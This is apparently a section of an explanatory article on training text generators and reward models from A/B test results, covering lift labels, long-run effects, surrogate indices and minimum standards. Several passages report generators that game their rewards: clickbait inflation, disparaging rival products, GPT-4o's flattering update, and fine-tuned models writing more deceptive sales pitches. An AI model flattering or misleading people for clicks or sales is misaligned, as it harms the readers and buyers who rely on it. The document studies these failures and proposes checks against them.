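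### More clicks and fewer purchases

Suppose a retailer shows two versions of an ad 100,000 times each.

| | Control | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2,000 | 2,200 | +10% |
| Purchases per click | 5.0% | 4.4% | −12% |
| Purchases | 100 | 96.8 | −3.2% |

The changes multiply (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968), so the variant gets 10% more clicks but 3.2% fewer sales. Purchases per click could have fallen by 9.1% without reducing sales. This would happen if 200 extra people clicked out of curiosity and bought nothing, while everyone else behaved as before. A larger fall means the variant lost buyers whom the control would have kept, perhaps because it left out the price or promised something the product page doesn't offer.

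An absolute reward based on clicks would also prefer the variant. Training on purchases per showing would fix the problem for either kind of reward, but it requires far more data. By the usual standard, detecting the 10% rise in clicks takes about 81,000 showings per version, while detecting the 3.2% fall in purchases takes about 15 million. Clicks and conversions can also rise together. ByteDance's videos raised both clicks and conversions per click.

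### Novelty, season and audience

People sometimes click on something because it is new. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes a Pinterest experiment with badges that ran for more than a year. The badges first raised the number of daily active users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%, so a forecast based on the early result would have been almost three times the later gain. The experts agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data.

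How much novelty distorts a lift label depends on the control. If a new subject line is tested against one that customers have seen for a year, all the extra clicks it gets for being new count as lift. The novelty effect that two lines share cancels out if both are new, as Upworthy's headlines were. A predictor trained on tests against an old control may rank new texts correctly but overestimate how much they will beat the control in the long run. The new texts' absolute click rates in those tests include the same novelty effect.

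Subtracting the baseline removes a season's effect on the overall click rate, but not its effect on the lift. "Arrives before Christmas" might beat the control by 20% in mid-December and lose to it in January. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a paper from Google's search ads group, reports that the effect of a change to the ads kept shifting with the season and with other updates. These shifts could be larger than the long-term effects under study, and the team found it practically impossible to correct for them with a model.

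The people in a short test also differ from the people the company serves over a year. Suppose half of a shop's customers visit daily and half visit about once a month. A one-week test includes nearly all of the first group but only about a fifth of the second, so daily visitors make up 83% of the sample. If the variant gains one sale per 1,000 daily visitors and loses one per 1,000 monthly visitors, the test shows a gain of 0.66 sales per 1,000 people, although the true average is zero. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias and list it among the field's open problems, and it would affect an absolute reward too.

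### Sales taken from elsewhere

A new email subject line adds 100 purchases through email, but 60 of those customers would otherwise have bought through the shop's app, so the company gains only 40 sales. Measured lift can also overstate the gain when a text persuades people to buy this week what they would have bought next month. Both errors come from what the company counts, not from the random assignment. Counting each customer's purchases in all channels fixes the first. Fixing the second requires a test long enough to capture the later drop in purchases.

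Timing can even reverse the result. In Airbnb's pricing experiments, the number of days between the booking and the stay can bias a short test so much that a price change looks good in the short run but is bad in the long run, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues name this as one of only three areas where reversals are relatively common. Although these experiments tested prices rather than wording, a generator that writes "only two left" or "book today" can also influence when people buy.

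Displacement distorts lift especially badly when the product that loses sales is also the control. Suppose a shop lists kettles A and B side by side, and each sells 100 a week. The shop rewrites A's description and, lacking a proper A/B test, uses B as the control.

| What the new description of A does | Sales of A | Sales of B | Lift (A minus B) | Change in A's own sales | Change in total sales |
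|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attracts 20 new buyers | 120 | 100 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Takes 20 buyers from B | 120 | 80 | +40 | +20 | 0 |
| Drives 20 of B's buyers away | 100 | 80 | +20 | 0 | −20 |

A reward based on A's own sales is correct in the first case and too high in the second. A reward based on lift is twice as high in the second case, and it is the same in the third case as in the first. A generator that maximises lift can therefore earn a high reward by writing descriptions that disparage the kettle next to A.

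In an A/B test each shopper sees only one version, so the variant can't take a buyer from the control on the same screen. The groups can still interfere if they compete for something. Meta's AdLlama test randomised advertisers, whose ads can compete for the same people's attention. If two groups of ads would get 100 clicks each and better wording moves three clicks from one group to the other, the test shows 103 against 97, a gain of 6.2%, although total clicks haven't changed. Meta's results don't indicate that its own 6.7% gain came from this, but a comparison between advertisers can't rule it out. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that tests that randomise users instead can't measure how a change affects advertisers or how advertisers respond to it.

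### Readers who learn

Google's research on its search ads shows how a gain can turn into a loss as users learn. Showing more ads on a page increases ad clicks at first, but if the ads are poor, users gradually stop looking at them. Hohnhold and colleagues call this ads blindness.

This slow change is hard to see in an ordinary test because the immediate effect of the extra ads is larger and keeps fluctuating. Google therefore compared users who see the same ads now but saw different ones before. In one design, two groups get different ads for several months, and then both get the same ads. Any remaining difference must come from what the users learned. In the other design, one group gets the new ads throughout. Each day, a new random sample of users who normally get the old ads also gets the new ones. Comparing the first group with each day's sample shows the learning as it happens.

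Across ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at a common rate. In an invented example with this pattern, extra ads raise clicks by 6% at once, but users then gradually become 8% less likely to click, with 63% of that decline in the first 60 days. After two weeks, clicks are still 4.2% above the baseline, so a test that ended then would clearly favour the extra ads. The gain is gone by about day 74, and clicks eventually settle 2.5% below the baseline.

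Based on its findings, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. The music service Pandora measured an even slower response to advertising. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept each at its own level of advertising for 21 months. Effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

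Both companies varied the advertising, not the wording of a text, but experiments with content quality show similar reversals. Facebook ranked posts for some users without several of its quality measures, mainly the ones against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users and were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

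Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases as exceptions. Most of the workshop's participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft, for instance, could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But the first exception Sigerson and colleagues list is content quality, which changes when a generator learns to write for clicks.

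Lift labels can hide a loss that affects both versions equally. Suppose a news site starts using exaggerated headlines and reassigns readers to the exaggerated or sober version for each article. In January the exaggerated version gets a 2.2% click rate and the sober one 2.0%. By December readers trust the site less, and the rates are 1.76% and 1.6%. The site has lost a fifth of its clicks, but the lift predictor's labels are the same because the exaggerated version's lift is 10% in both months. The loss cancels like any other context effect. Absolute click rates would show the decline, although a model that takes the date as an input might attribute it to the date. To attribute the loss to the exaggerated headlines, the site would have to keep each reader in the same group for months, as Google and Pandora did.

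### What generators learn from test results

A generator trained on past winners can overuse whatever helped them win. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) reports that the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that standard DPO on Upworthy's tests made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common.

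Upworthy's tests measured the effect of a word like "shocking" when readers seldom saw it. Even if the measured lift was real, the data don't show whether it would persist on a site where almost half the headlines use the word.

Some of the lift may also have been noise. Sudhir illustrates the data with two headlines for one article about the death penalty. One got 19 clicks in 3,017 showings and the other got 26 in 2,974. He attributes the second headline's 38% higher click rate to framing. With so few clicks, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally good headlines more than a quarter of the time.

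The proposed remedy is to give the generator explanations of why headlines won, along with the test results. A language model reads small batches of test pairs and suggests explanations, for example that the winners left a question open or put a person at the centre. The researchers check whether adding each explanation improves the generated headlines across the whole training set, then search for the best combination. They fine-tune the generator with these explanations in the prompt. The explanations are meant to control the direction in which the generator moves from its starting point, while the usual DPO penalty limits how far it moves.

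*From What Works to Why It Works* reports that human evaluators preferred its method's headlines in 38% of cases and those from standard fine-tuning in 31.5%. Clickbait and exaggeration fell, and the vocabulary stayed richer. The gains were largest with little training data. Penalising clickbait directly, or using explanations from human experts, didn't improve every measure at once. These results are decent evidence that the method avoids the worst faults of standard fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about business results, because an evaluator's preference is another proxy and doesn't show whether readers click, subscribe or come back. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) instead leaves the language model unchanged and steers its word choice with two other models, one that rewards engaging features and one that penalises clickbait. The editor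 can adjust the balance between the two for each headline.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

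The checks before release mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let volunteers try some models early.

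A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this failure wasn't specific to lift predictors. The A/B test did measure lift, correctly as far as anyone can tell, and users did like the model better at first. However, OpenAI publishes no figures from the test, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes.

The best-known experiment on this theme comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write pairs of sales pitches for the same product. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the pitches that most customers preferred, and in a second version also trained it to predict the customers' reasoning. They did the same with campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news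 articles. They then used GPT-4o to check for false or misleading claims. The table shows results for the second version.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
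| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports 6.3% more sales together with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The election figures also combine results from different models. The sales were simulated, and the sales figure is the amount by which the share of simulated choices won exceeds one half.

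The absolute numbers are small. Llama's 14% rise is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 across 1,024 test products, which is well within sampling error. Qwen's rise in false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be chance. The next clearest change in the table is Llama's fall on the same task, from about 80 to 57. Across all the kinds of harmful text that El and Zou looked for, 18 of 20 comparisons got worse after training, so training probably does tend to increase harmful text. But the effect is far less uniform than the paper's title implies, and the models are small by current standards.

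Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing. The check didn't cover what happens after delivery, for example when a buyer finds that a smartwatch case described as silicone isn't silicone. The simulated customers also had to prefer one of the two pitches, so a sale for one was always a loss for the other. The reward would not have changed if both pitches had made the customers distrust the seller.

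### Proxies that track the long-run outcome

Companies can't wait a year for every label, but a short-run proxy is often enough. Participants in the workshop found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, the short-run effect on the same metric that matters in the long run. For example, a retailer that cares about annual spending can measure two weeks of spending instead of clicks. This assumes that early and late effects have the same sign and roughly proportional sizes. The proxy works poorly for rare events such as holiday bookings, for new products, and where a company can raise revenue now in ways that annoy its customers.

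A surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed, combines several short-run measures. The company first uses historical records to predict the long-run outcome from short-run outcomes s and customer characteristics x:

index(s, x) = average long-run outcome of past customers with the same s and x.

It then runs a short experiment, computes the index for every participant, and subtracts the control group's average from the variant group's. The difference estimates the long-run lift, and a lift predictor could learn from this estimate instead of from clicks.

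*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for correctly estimating a version's long-run effect from short-run outcomes. Assignment to the versions must be random, or as good as random given x. The version must affect the long-run outcome only through the short-run outcomes. The relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes must be the same in the historical records as in the new experiment.

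Misleading text violates the second condition. Two customers each click once and buy once, but one of them feels cheated and never comes back. The index gives both the same value unless it includes something like returns or complaints. A generator that optimises the index may also violate the third condition, because it searches for ways to raise s, and a click gained through exaggeration may be worth less than the clicks in the records.

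Historical records also mix causation with correlation. Keen customers click more and spend more, so the index may predict €10 of extra spending per click when a click causes only €2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this kind of confounding exaggerates long-run effects, and that short-run engagement can rise while long-run retention falls. Sigerson and colleagues note that in Pandora's experiment, estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

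Surrogate indices have nevertheless done well in some tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which customers to target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue was not detectably better than the company's existing policy.

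Netflix has published the largest check, covering 200 A/B tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that decisions based on the surrogate index after two weeks would have matched decisions based on two-month results 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% were significant improvements after two months, and it would have launched 65% of all such improvements. If these figures describe the same decisions, only about one result in ten was an improvement worth launching, so never launching anything would have matched about 90% of the time. Some of the mismatches are due to noise in the two-month results, not errors in the index.

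Companies with many past experiments can learn a proxy from those instead. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), by Tripuraneni and colleagues, looks for the weighted sum of short-run metrics that best serves as the primary outcome of future tests. This avoids confusing keen customers with effective texts, because each experiment changes s by random assignment. The workshop's participants preferred such proxies wherever a company has enough long experiments, but few companies do.

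However, long-run and short-run effects can be correlated across experiments even if neither version did anything. If one group happens to contain more keen customers, both its clicks and its later spending will be too high. To remove this bias, the company can randomly split each experiment's customers into two halves, then measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

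Using proxies from past experiments means assuming that the next experiment will resemble the earlier ones, and Sigerson and colleagues give an example of how optimisation can break that assumption. A company finds that changes which raise activity on day 7 also raise activity on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Day 7 activity rises, but the reason it used to predict day 60 activity is gone. A reward model trained on human-written texts has the same problem once a generator is optimised to score highly on it.

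### Measuring the generator's own results

A company can measure the business outcome directly, without a proxy, by keeping a long-running holdout group. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes how Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all of them to measure the combined long-term effect. A retailer could leave 2% of its customers on human-written emails for a year and compare their total spending with everyone else's. The comparison would include the effects of returns, lost trust, and purchases moved from other weeks or channels.

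The holdout is valid only if the groups stay fixed and the generated emails don't affect the held-out customers, for instance by damaging the shop's reputation. It also gives one number for everything the generator did that year, so if the company retrained the generator four times, the holdout can't show which version helped. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies usually stop tests with very large effects early and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes, so the existing long experiments are a skewed sample. They still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are enough to find out whether a proxy works.

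Fresh A/B tests on the generator's own texts are quicker. They show whether the reward model is still right about the kind of text the generator now writes, which old tests can't. *LOLA* makes these tests more efficient by treating each prediction as if it came from earlier showings. If the model predicts a 2% click rate and the developers count the prediction as 1,000 showings, the headline starts with 20 imaginary clicks. After 3,000 real showings with 45 clicks, the combined total is 65 clicks in 4,000 showings, an estimated rate of about 1.6%. The algorithm keeps showing the headlines that could still be the best and shifts traffic away from the rest. A poor prediction loses its influence as real data comes in, as long as the site has enough traffic and readers' tastes don't change during the test. But the algorithm counts only clicks, so a headline that attracts clicks but drives subscribers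 away still gets most of the traffic.

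## How can absolute information be put back?

Comparisons within a context don't determine absolute quality, so that information has to come from other data, such as measured outcomes, comparisons between contexts or the control's known rate. A company that only needs to know whether a text is good enough can set a minimum standard instead.

### Training on levels and comparisons together

A hybrid loss adds a pointwise and a pairwise term. For a pair of texts with measured outcomes r₁ and r₂, where text 1 did better, it is

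(s₁ − r₁)² + (s₂ − r₂)² + λ × (−log σ(s₁ − s₂)).

The squared errors pull each score s towards the measured outcome, the pairwise term pushes the better text's score above the other's, and λ sets the balance between them. Developers need the measured outcomes to train this way, because win-loss labels record only which text did better, not how well each did.

Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, use a loss of this kind at Alibaba. Their reward model scores an advertiser's spending pattern over a day by predicting the value of the ad showings it wins, relative to the budget. They had 200,000 daily patterns from 10,000 advertisers. (The paper prints the pairwise term without its minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimising it would train the model to rank patterns backwards.)

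| Training loss | Error in predicted level | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise only | 38.2% | 65.0% |
| Pairwise only | 196.0% | 71.3% |
| Both | 31.6% | 75.1% |

The level error is a percentage with a maximum of 200%. The pairwise model's 196% isn't very informative, since its scores have no unit and nobody rescaled them to match the outcomes. The hybrid also ordered pairs better than the pairwise loss alone, which is more informative. But the paper's definition of a pair doesn't require both patterns to come from the same advertiser, so some of that gain may come from telling advertisers apart. In live tests the complete system raised sales value by about 3%, but those tests don't isolate the effect of the loss.

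The weight λ must be chosen carefully because the two loss terms are smallest at different score gaps. On page A, the squared errors are smallest when the scores differ by 0.5 points, and the pairwise loss is smallest when they differ by 1.68, which reproduces the 84% win probability. With λ at 1, the scores that minimize the total loss are 0.91 for the control and 1.59 for the variant. Their average is still the correct 1.25, but the implied lift is 0.68 points. If developers enter the rates as 0.010 and 0.015 and leave λ at 1, the squared errors have little effect and the implied lift becomes 28 percentage points. *PRInTS* (2025), on reward models for agents that search for information over many steps, makes each pair's weight proportional to its measured gap, because a small gap may be noise.

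Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, isolate what the level adds. If e is the error of each score in a context and ē is the average error, then

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē².

Suppose a model predicts conversion rates of 2.0% and 2.7% for the two texts on page A, and the actual rates are 1.0% and 1.5%. The mean squared error, in squared percentage points, is 1.22. Of that, 1.21 comes from overestimating the page's average rate, and 0.01 comes from overestimating the difference between texts within the page. Value difference regression trains only on the within-page error.

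Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen models on people's helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned from both parts of the error, one ignored the level (the prompt's average rating), and one was trained with the levels shuffled among prompts. Each model then picked the best 30% of all the responses to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses picked by the model with correct levels averaged 0.118 points higher than those picked by the model without levels, and 0.111 higher than those picked by the model with shuffled levels. The model with correct levels was slightly worse than the one without levels at ordering responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). On a second data set it was better at that too (68.1% against 65.0%), so learning the level doesn't always reduce accuracy within contexts.

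Models trained only on comparisons can also learn something about absolute quality, because one network scores every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six existing reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, by subtracting each model's average score for reference responses to the same prompt. This left rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the top 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, with the largest fall in a pairwise model. A developer who wants to select texts across contexts should therefore try the raw scores before subtracting a baseline, although pairwise training doesn't guarantee that those scores reflect absolute quality.

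### Comparing texts from different contexts

A comparison between a text on page A and one on page B links the two pages' scores. Connecting n pages requires at least n − 1 such links. Developers can then rank texts from different pages, though the scores still have no natural zero.

Sun and colleagues argue that these comparisons also produce more accurate labels. Two answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. If the true gap between two such answers has a variance of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, annotators pick the better answer about 67% of the time. If average quality varies as much between prompts as answer quality varies within a prompt, pairing answers from different prompts doubles the variance of the gap, and annotators are right about 73% of the time.

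Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs for each of six language models and used them to pick the best of 500 answers. Training on pairs from different prompts led to better picks than training on pairs from the same prompt. The advantage was large when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality and small when they differed widely.

The labels came from existing reward models, though, which score every prompt on one scale. People may have no such scale for comparing a good recipe with a mediocre legal summary. The test also only required choosing among answers to one prompt, so it doesn't show whether the levels of different prompts were right.

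Comparing click or sales data across contexts brings back the context effects that comparisons within a test cancel. Page B's control converts 10% of visitors and page A's variant 1.5%, so page B's text wins almost every time, mostly because of the page. A company forecasting sales needs information about these context effects, but the model may again credit the wording for the effect of a popular subject, as with question headlines on celebrity stories.

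### Learning from A/A tests

In an A/A test, both groups of visitors see the same version. Companies run these tests to check their random assignment and to measure how much results vary by chance. Each test gives a rate for one text but no second text to pair it with.

Shankar, Sinha and Fiterau (2025), in *Combining A/A Data and LLMs for Improved Content Evaluation*, an Adobe Research publication, propose a way to train on such results alongside ordinary A/B tests. In a draft with the same title, Shankar and Fiterau divide the unpaired texts into a high-click and a low-click set and compare the sets as wholes. A text's score is its probability under the trained generator relative to the starting model, much as in DPO. Training penalises violations of this condition for every threshold t:

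average shortfall below t in the high-click set ≤ average shortfall below t in the low-click set.

A text's shortfall at a threshold t is t minus its score, or zero if it scores above t. The condition is that the high-click texts have an average shortfall no larger than that of the low-click texts at every threshold, which economists call second-order stochastic dominance. If the high-click texts score 1 and 3 and the low-click texts score 0 and 2, their average shortfalls at a threshold of 2 are 0.5 and 1. The condition holds at every other threshold too, even though one low-click text outscores one high-click text.

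When A/B data were scarce, the additional A/A data raised accuracy by almost five percentage points. BERT, a much smaller language model, barely improved. Shankar and Fiterau simulated the A/A data by taking a public archive of headline tests and keeping only one random headline from some of the tests.

This method can use results from texts that have only one version, but it recovers little information about absolute quality. Dividing the texts into two sets discards their exact click rates, and the high-click set can contain dull headlines on popular stories. Unpaired data also constrain the model less, so Shankar and Fiterau had to add a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

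A more direct use of an A/A test is to measure the control's click rate. If each group has 2,000 showings and the click rate is 3%, pooling the two groups reduces the standard error from 0.38 to 0.27 percentage points.

### Adding the control's rate to the lift

An anchored prediction is a sum:

predicted rate = control's rate + predicted lift.

On page B, adding the predicted lift of 1 point to the control's 10% gives a predicted rate of 11%. In the retailer's first email campaign, the same sum is only 0.3%, too low for sending the emails to be profitable. Adding the control's rate doesn't change the ranking of texts on a page, but it provides the absolute level needed to decide whether to use any of them.

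An error in either part causes an equal error in the sum. The forecast is one point too high if the control actually converts 9% or if the true lift is zero. The table assumes that the two errors are independent and that the lift predictor has a standard error of 0.5 points.

| Visitors used to measure the control | Error in the control's rate | Error in the predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 1.07 points |
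| 10,000 | 0.30 points | 0.58 points |
| 100,000 | 0.09 points | 0.51 points |

A control that has run for months often has plenty of data, so the lift predictor soon becomes the main source of random error in the forecast. But more traffic doesn't correct an outdated control rate. If the control converted 10% in December but converts 8% in January, a predicted lift of one percentage point should give a forecast of 9%, not 11%. A long-running holdout that keeps some customers on the control can keep its measured rate current.

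The lift and the anchor must refer to the same control. If the 11% variant becomes the new control, adding the old +1 point to it would wrongly predict 12%. If developers chose a text for its high score, they should shrink its predicted lift before adding it. If the model predicts log ratios, they should multiply the control's rate by the exponential of the prediction, so the forecast on page B is 10% × exp(0.095) = 11%. Bradley-Terry scores must first be converted into percentage points or log ratios.

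A new product has no control, so a second model has to predict the anchor from the product, audience and date. This is as hard as predicting any other absolute level, but an error shifts the predicted scores of all the product's texts by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice among them.

The reward model's own average score is a poor substitute for a measured rate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to improve selection across prompts with a fitted formula that weighted the average score of reference responses separately from each response's distance from that average. Compared with using raw scores, the formula changed the average rating of the selected responses by only −0.011 to +0.018 points. A likely reason is that it only recombined scores the model had already given.

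### Minimum standards

Some requirements shouldn't be open to trade, such as a ban on false claims. A floor is a minimum standard that a text must meet whatever its lift:

choose the text with the highest lift among those that pass every check.

If none passes, the company keeps the control, provided the control passes too.

A weighted sum, such as the mixture of performance and quality rewards in *AgenticGen*, lets a high lift make up for poor accuracy. Suppose a text's score is its percentage lift plus 10 times its probability of being accurate. A text with a 6% lift and a 60% chance of being accurate scores 12, beating a safer text with a 2% lift and a 95% chance, which scores 11.5. With a weight of 20, the safer text wins by 21 to 18, but another text with a 10% lift and a 60% chance would score 22. Whatever the weight, a large enough lift can make up for poor accuracy, and optimisation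 favours texts that achieve this. Requiring at least a 90% probability of being accurate rejects both risky texts. But this floor treats 91% and 99% alike, so developers may still want to reward accuracy above it.

Some floors are rules that need no reward model. Mou and colleagues list industry rules for spotting faulty spending patterns, such as using more than 10% of the day's budget within 15 minutes or less than 90% over the day. They also accept a gain in sales only if total spending stays within 2% of the comparison system's. In a second live test, sales rose by 5.1% and spending by 4.6%. That wouldn't meet the 2% limit, although those campaigns had a target return on ad spending as well as a budget.

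A floor depends on a check to catch the texts that fall below it, and the check is more likely to miss one when more texts are generated. Suppose 20 of 100 generated texts contain a false claim and the checker has a 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 64%, and if false claims raise lift, the company will probably choose a text that contains one. With five texts, one of which contains a false claim, the chance that it gets through is 5%.

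When no rule captures the standard, judges can supply it. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the candidates, a kind of vote that Wang and colleagues had left out of their training data. The reward is

R(y) = log(share who choose y / share who reject everything),

and a text with a reward above zero counts as acceptable. In this example, 100 people see two taglines:

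| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign | 50 | 20 | 30 | +0.51 | −0.41 |
| Second campaign | 5 | 2 | 93 | −2.92 | −3.84 |

Tagline A leads tagline B by 0.92 in both campaigns, so a Bradley-Terry model couldn't distinguish the two campaigns. The rejections show that A is acceptable in the first campaign and that neither tagline is acceptable in the second.

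Developers have to keep the rejections in their natural proportion. If they deleted half the rejections to balance the data, every reward would rise by 0.69, and tagline B in the first campaign would look acceptable.

Rho and Lee tested the idea on text generation with film-review data. With ordinary best-of-N selection, the number of unacceptable picks more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their method instead generates texts in small batches and stops when one passes a calibrated threshold. If none does, the system can withhold an answer or refer the request to a person. The method reduced unacceptable picks by 70%.

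This method sets a separate zero point for each prompt, because people demand more precision from a factual answer than from a story. The zero point separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones but doesn't predict how many people will buy.

People's standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines chatbot comparisons in which 17.0% of votes were "both are bad". It tests whether changes in the prompts, models and interface explain a rise in these votes, and attributes the unexplained part to stricter judges. A reward model trained on last year's rejections may therefore accept texts that people would now reject.

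Score thresholds don't transfer well between data sets either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a data set. In the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On a different data set, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. Developers need new absolute labels to check a threshold whenever the kind of text changes.
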